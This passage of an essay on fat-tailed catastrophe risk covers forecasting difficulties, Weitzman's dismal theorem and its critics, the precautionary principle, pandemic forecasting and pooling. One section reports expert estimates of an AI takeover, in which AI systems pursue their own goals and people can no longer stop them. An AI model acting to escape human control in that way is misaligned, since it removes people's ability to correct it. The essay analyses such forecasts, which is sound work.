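Some of titotal's other reasons concern the problem itself. Every estimate of extinction risk includes some invented numbers, and the available data cover much smaller events. Because a probability can be arbitrarily close to zero, a bad guess can be wrong by a factor of a million. Errors also build up when forecasters multiply the probabilities of many steps. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages, but success at one stage made success at the next more likely.

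The remaining reasons concern how people make forecasts. Someone who knows nothing about a danger may say 5 percent to sound humble, although ignorance alone doesn't make an event that likely. Vivid films, a wish to avoid bad news and attachment to one's own field can distort a guess. Forecasters also copy one another, so agreement among them is weak evidence. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the same question that AI researchers had answered. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent for the researchers. Kauk thinks the models probably repeat what is in their training data, which includes published surveys.

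titotal concludes that such estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them. This is a fair judgement of any single figure for extinction. Comparisons by the same people are more useful, such as the fivefold increase in AI risk between slow and rapid progress, because some of their biases should affect both answers equally.

### Whether an AI catastrophe is a low-probability event

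Some experts think an AI catastrophe is a substantial risk. In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control what happens on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He puts the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

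A week later, Christiano told Patel (2026), in the interview *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, and significantly above 10 percent if developers took no precautions that slowed them down. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current path. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of recent mathematical results from AI systems had influenced his view. Christiano stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

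*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists experts' estimates of the chance of AI "doom", which range from 99.9 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 percent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. The median expert on the 2026 panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 1 percent, even assuming rapid progress. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything could kill a tenth of humanity.

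These forecasts don't all describe the same event. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover, but the panel would not count a takeover that killed few people as a catastrophe. This difference in definitions probably explains part of the gap, though hardly all of it.

The passage of time will at first do little to show which forecasts of an AI takeover are right. A year without a takeover favours a forecast of 0.01 percent for that year over one of 10 percent by only 1.1 to 1, because both forecasters thought a takeover was unlikely. Christiano's forecast about superintelligence is easier to test, provided that developers don't slow down.

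Writers on global risk often describe their subject as "low-probability, high-consequence" events. This is accurate for large asteroid impacts, but whether other risks are low-probability can depend on the period considered. The superforecasters estimated a 9 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, or about one in 800 per year. That risk is low in a single year but not over a lifetime.

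Describing an AI takeover as a tail risk assumes that people like Christiano are wrong. If the risk is 10 percent in a single year, a takeover is one of the main possibilities to plan for, and the case for worrying about it doesn't depend on a fat tail. The description is also hard to defend for someone who is unsure whether Christiano is right. A person who gives his 10 percent estimate a one in ten chance of being right, and otherwise believes the risk is 0.01 percent, should still put it at about 1 percent for the coming year.

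## What fat tails change in decisions

Cost-benefit analysis, the usual way to decide how much to spend on protecting against a danger, multiplies each possible loss by its probability and adds the results. If the tail is fat enough, that sum may be infinite, or it may depend almost entirely on outcomes nobody has seen. Economists have argued about what to do in such cases since Weitzman published the dismal theorem in 2009.

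### The dismal theorem

The theorem concerns how much people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit of consumption in the future. Let today's consumption be 1 and future consumption, after subtracting climate damage, be $C$. An extra unit is worth more to people who have little. Under a standard assumption, constant relative risk aversion, its value is $C^{-\eta}$, where $\eta$ (eta) measures risk aversion. Weitzman considers $\eta = 2$ plausible. An extra unit is then worth 100 times as much if consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth.

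If $Y$ is the logarithm of $C$, this value equals $e^{-\eta Y}$. The sacrifice worth making today is its average over all possible futures:

$$E[M] = \beta\,E[e^{-\eta Y}] = \beta\int e^{-\eta y} f(y)\,dy$$

Here $f$ is the probability density of $Y$, and $\beta$ reduces the weight of the future simply because it comes later. If $Y$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and a known standard deviation $s$, the average is finite and equals $\beta e^{-\eta\mu+\eta^2s^2/2}$. But if the forecaster doesn't know $s$, the forecast for $Y$ can have power-law tails, as Weitzman's statistical result showed. With $\eta$ at 2, each drop of 1 in $Y$ makes an extra unit 7.4 times as valuable. The density also falls with each drop, but by a factor that approaches 1, so far enough down the tail, value times density grows without limit and the average is infinite.

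Weitzman makes the answer finite by setting a floor $D$ below which consumption can't fall. The floor depends on $\lambda$, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower chance of its own destruction:

$$D = \left[1+(\eta-1)\lambda\right]^{-1/(\eta-1)}$$

Studies of what people pay to reduce their own risk of death suggest a $\lambda$ of about 100 for one life, measured in multiples of average consumption. With $\eta$ at 2, that puts the floor at 1 percent of today's consumption. $\lambda$ is presumably much higher for a whole civilisation, and a value of 1,000 would lower the floor to 0.1 percent.

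The table shows how much the floor matters when $Y$ has mean 0, $\eta$ is 2 and $\beta$ is 1. In the middle column, the forecaster knows that the standard deviation is 1. In the last column, the forecaster has only ten observations with that standard deviation.

| Lowest possible consumption, as a share of today's | Value of a sure unit, known spread | Value of a sure unit, ten observations |
|---|---|---|
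| 10 percent | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| 1 percent | 7.4 | 22 |
| 0.1 percent | 7.4 | 69 |
| 0.01 percent | 7.4 | 381 |
| No floor | 7.4 | infinite |

With 100 observations, the average is still infinite if consumption has no floor, but value times density starts its final rise only when consumption is about $10^{-21}$ of today's, which is too little for anyone to live on. Any floor between 1 and 0.01 percent of today's consumption gives nearly the same answer. As with the earlier forecasts, the fat tail matters in practice only when evidence is scarce.

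### Which assumptions carry the result

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that treating zero consumption as infinitely bad leads to absurd choices. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the probability of a collision is one in $10^{1,000,000}$. Nordhaus would treat zero consumption as extremely bad, but not infinitely so.

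Nordhaus also looked for a fat tail in the economic record of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail exponent was 4.2 for falls in output per person of more than about 15 percent over a decade, and 2.4, with a standard error of 0.75, for falls of more than 70 percent. Nordhaus concludes that an exponent of 3 would give an infinite average only if risk aversion were at least 4, which seems too high. But this confuses the exceedance exponent with the density exponent, and the correct limit is 3. An exponent of 2.4 therefore leaves little margin if risk aversion is 2. The most extreme observations all come from Liberia, which could trade with and get help from countries that had not collapsed, whereas a global disaster might leave no such countries.

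Nordhaus also objects that the theorem contains no policy. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect the choice of policy, however much harm they could do.

In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, a reply to an earlier version of this critique, Weitzman (2009) accepts that nobody would pay an infinite amount, but repeats that any finite answer depends on where the analyst cuts off the tail. Nordhaus argues that ancient ice cores rule out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C. Weitzman answers that limits of this kind don't cap how much people could lose. He still wants economists to do cost-benefit analysis, as long as they show how the results change with different assumptions about extremes. The problem doesn't arise for most decisions, because they put only a small part of society's wealth at risk.

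Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, examines which objections survive if the model is made more realistic. If society could transfer consumption to the future with certainty, an infinite value for the first unit would show only that it should transfer something. The best amount would still be less than everything. But cutting emissions doesn't buy a certain benefit. Suppose that the density of warming $T$ falls as $T^{-g}$ and consumption falls as $T^{-\gamma}$. Expected welfare is then finite only if

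$$g > 1+\gamma(\eta-1)$$

A simple model of climate feedbacks gives a $g$ of 2, and Nordhaus's damage model has a $\gamma$ of 2. With those values, the condition fails once risk aversion reaches 1.5. With Weitzman's steeper damage curve, it fails at about 1.15. So adopting a policy doesn't necessarily remove the problem.

Millner grants that physics may limit how much the planet can warm by any given date, but the average can still be infinite if consumption reaches zero at some temperature below that limit. The result therefore depends most on how bad very low consumption is assumed to be. Millner shows that a common alternative formula, which treats zero consumption as only finitely bad, gives finite answers even with fat tails.

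Millner goes further and says that policy choices then don't depend on events of very low probability. This is too strong, because the theorem behind it shows that some probabilities are small enough to ignore, but not how small they must be. If extinction is a billion times as bad as some other loss, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is still a thousand times as bad as that loss.

If consumption falls almost to zero, people die, so the analyst must also decide whether to judge a future by the survivors' average welfare or by the total. These models mostly leave out this ethical question. Millner prefers a total that counts only each person's welfare above a fixed level, which gives catastrophes less weight.

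### A precautionary principle for ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue against using cost-benefit analysis when an action could cause ruin, their term for severe public harm that can spread through a whole system and can't be undone. In their view, if people suspect that an action carries this risk, those who want to take it must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They consider ordinary risk management enough for thin-tailed risks and for harm that stays local.

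One argument against accepting even a small risk of ruin is that repeated risks accumulate. A one-in-10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable once, but after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is 63 percent, and after 50,000 it is over 99 percent. These figures assume that later risks are as large as the first. If each were half the size of the one before, the total chance would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

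Taleb and colleagues also argue that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no benefit can justify it. This raises the asteroid problem again, because a one-in-a-trillion chance of an infinite loss looks as bad as a one-in-ten chance. They avoid this by treating some probabilities as practically zero, such as the chance that an ordinary natural variation ends life, since life on Earth has survived trillions of them. But deciding which probabilities count as zero requires the kind of estimate that the principle was meant to avoid.

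Decisions about genetically modified crops depend heavily on that judgement. Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on the crops because they can crossbreed with wild plants and spread, whereas the harm from small-scale nuclear power would be mostly local. Weitzman, as mentioned earlier, found the same crops reassuring because of natural selection. Taleb and colleagues think natural selection protects us only when changes start small and spread slowly, but farmers can plant a new variety over a huge area within years.

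The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has objected that strong precautionary principles can forbid both action and inaction. For example, reflecting sunlight to cool the planet might disrupt the climate everywhere, but so might letting the planet warm. Taleb and colleagues answer that it is better to remove the source of a threat, in this case by cutting emissions, than to add a new intervention. That is sensible advice while cuts can still work, but if they came too late, the principle wouldn't help us choose which danger to accept.

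A more familiar objection to the precautionary principle is that nothing is perfectly safe, even crossing the road. Taleb and colleagues reply that one pedestrian's death doesn't spread to others. The principle is easiest to defend for something like mirror life, where the harm could spread irreversibly and people would lose relatively little by not creating the organisms.

### The dispute over pandemic forecasts

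In March 2020, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis warned that governments were making drastic decisions about COVID-19 without reliable data. In June, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner argued in *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* that epidemic forecasts had a poor record and blamed bad data, wrong assumptions and groupthink, among other causes. Taleb, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Cirillo replied in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that forecasters and their critics both wrongly expected a single number to be informative.

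Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo argued that with a tail exponent of about 1.13, an average needs $10^{14}$ observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a normal distribution. They also objected to a comparison by Ioannidis and other colleagues, who had likened the daily risk of dying from COVID-19 for people under 65 in many badly hit places to the risk of driving between 13 and 101 miles. Their objection was that infections, unlike car accidents, cause more infections, so a risk that is small for each person can still be enormous for a society.

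They also thought waiting for better data was a mistake, because evidence of an extreme event arrives too late to prevent it. They recommended stopping superspreading events, quarantining travellers from distant places and using cheap measures such as masks. They described lockdowns as a consequence of not taking these steps early, and warned that lockdowns could do lasting damage.

Ioannidis and Taleb agreed on more than their tone suggested. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, and Taleb rejected single-number forecasts as a basis for decisions. Ioannidis and colleagues also favoured forecasting a whole distribution. The statistician Andrew Gelman, who discussed both papers in *(Some) forecasting for COVID-19 has failed* (2020), thought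 single-number forecasts were nearly useless but said that forecasting distributions is very hard.

Later results support Gelman. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* evaluated 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases one to four weeks ahead. When major waves were growing, ranges that should have contained the true number 95 percent of the time did so less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* found that about two-thirds of models did no better than assuming cases would stay the same.

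These failures show how hard it is to predict the growth of an epidemic, but they don't show that pandemic deaths have an infinite mean. Acting early can be justified without an infinite mean. A quarantine for travellers is worthwhile if it costs much less than the expected harm it prevents, and a modest chance of a global epidemic can be enough to make that true. The argument is weaker for expensive measures, where the size of the benefit matters more. Hospitals also still need at least a rough estimate to decide how many beds to prepare.

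### Why pooling stops working

Insurance works by pooling many separate risks. If losses are independent and have a finite variance, the average loss per member varies only a tenth as much in a pool 100 times as large. The insurer can then charge each member a little more than the expected loss and almost always have enough to pay claims.

Suppose instead that each member's loss is at least 1 and follows a power law with exponent 0.7, and that each pays 100 into a fund. The chance that at least one loss is larger than the whole fund is 15 percent with 100 members, 47 percent with 10,000, and 92 percent with a million. The fund grows in proportion to the membership, but the typical largest loss grows faster. If the exponent were 1.5, the chance would fall from one in 10,000 with 100 members to one in a million with a million members.

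An insurer can protect itself by limiting what it pays on each policy. The policyholder, the victims or the government must then bear the rest of the loss.

Pooling also fails if everyone suffers losses at once, which Trout and colleagues warn could happen to businesses that use the same AI model. Economists often argue that a government can treat a public risk lightly because it spreads the cost over millions of taxpayers, but Millner points out that this assumes the risk is unrelated to people's other risks. In a global catastrophe, most taxpayers would be losing income just when the government needed their money, and other countries might all be unable to lend.

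### Capping losses, changing the system and buying information

One practical response is to keep cost-benefit analysis but cap the loss. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses a calculation by the economist Simon Dietz that capped the loss from climate change at 99 percent of consumption. The average damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide was $224 to $445, depending on future emissions and on how much weight the calculation gave to later losses and to poorer people. An official US estimate from the same model was $43, although it used a higher discount rate. Dietz's results still depended on the choice of discounting, so the risk of catastrophe didn't determine them by itself.

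Such a cap is partly an ethical choice. Frank asks whether a civilisation is worth more than the sum of the values of its members' lives. Frank also argues that economists advising governments have a duty not to hide the possibility of catastrophe behind a neat estimate.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2025), argue that standard cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on prevention, even without counting future generations. As a rough example, suppose a programme reduces the chance that everyone in the United States dies by one in 10,000. With 340 million people, that saves 34,000 lives on average, which is worth $340 billion if saving one life is worth $10 million. This calculation doesn't require assuming a tail exponent, but the reduction in risk is usually the hardest number to estimate.

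*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) counts future generations and finds large benefits from halving all human-caused catastrophic risk for a century. The benefits are smaller if future years count for less. The paper assumes that the risk can be halved.

Another response is to change the system so that disasters stop sooner. The earlier containment example showed that this can do far more against the largest disasters than reducing the number of releases. Buffers such as food stocks and spare hospital beds can also help by giving people time to respond before one failure causes the next.

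Taleb and colleagues recommend barriers that keep shocks from spreading. These barriers are worth more when the tail is fatter. With an exponent of 0.5 and a world of 8 billion people, the average event in the earlier example killed about 179,000 people. If barriers that never fail split the world into 100 separate populations of 80 million, the average falls to about 18,000. With an exponent of 1.5, the average is about 3 deaths with or without barriers, so they would hardly be worth building. Real barriers leak, and they can also keep out help.

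Learning more before deciding can also be worthwhile. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new technology is dangerous, and a dangerous one has a 10 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $10 billion, so a precaution that costs $5 billion and removes the risk is worth taking. A study that showed whether the technology is dangerous would have a 90 percent chance of saving that $5 billion, so it would be worth up to $4.5 billion, provided the results came in time.

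For climate change, Weitzman doubts that it would. About 70 percent of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air is still there after 10 years, 35 percent after a century and 20 percent after a thousand years. If we wait to see how bad the warming gets, we could find out too late to reverse the damage. By contrast, waiting to release a new technology usually leaves open the choice of whether to release it.

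### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

If possible harms can be arbitrarily large, tiny probabilities can dominate every decision. Suppose an action would remove a one-in-$10^{20}$ chance of losing $10^{30}$ future lives. On average it would save ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive, so it would seem to justify almost any sacrifice. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this problem "Pascal's mugging", since a mugger could take anyone's money by making a big enough threat.

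One common argument for protecting future generations implies that governments should reduce existential risk even if this requires extreme sacrifices from people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think a democratic government can't base its policy on that argument, so they rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis instead.

Nordhaus and Millner suggest a limit on how bad any outcome can be, which prevents the mugging if the limit is low enough. But close to the limit, even a huge amount of extra harm hardly counts. Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold has a different flaw, because the result depends on how the analyst divides up the risk. A danger with a one-in-a-million chance each year falls below a threshold of one in 100,000, but its chance over a century is one in 10,000, which is above the threshold.

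A better reply is that more extreme claims should usually get lower probabilities. If the probability of a harm is inversely proportional to its size raised to the power of 1.5, a threat a thousand times as large counts for only about a thirtieth as much. For larger threats to count for less, probability must fall faster than size grows. A power law must meet the same condition to have a finite mean, and the condition is just as hard to verify for harms beyond all experience. The action might also cause the disaster instead of preventing it. At one in $10^{20}$, nobody has evidence that one effect is likelier than the other, so there is little reason to act. Some philosophers accept that tiny probabilities should dominate decisions, because they find the alternatives even stranger.

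This worry hardly applies to risks of one in 100 or one in 1,000, which people take seriously in ordinary life. Governments act on smaller probabilities too. As *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* mentions, the Netherlands designs its dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones. For decades, the dykes along the most densely populated part of the coast were required to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years.
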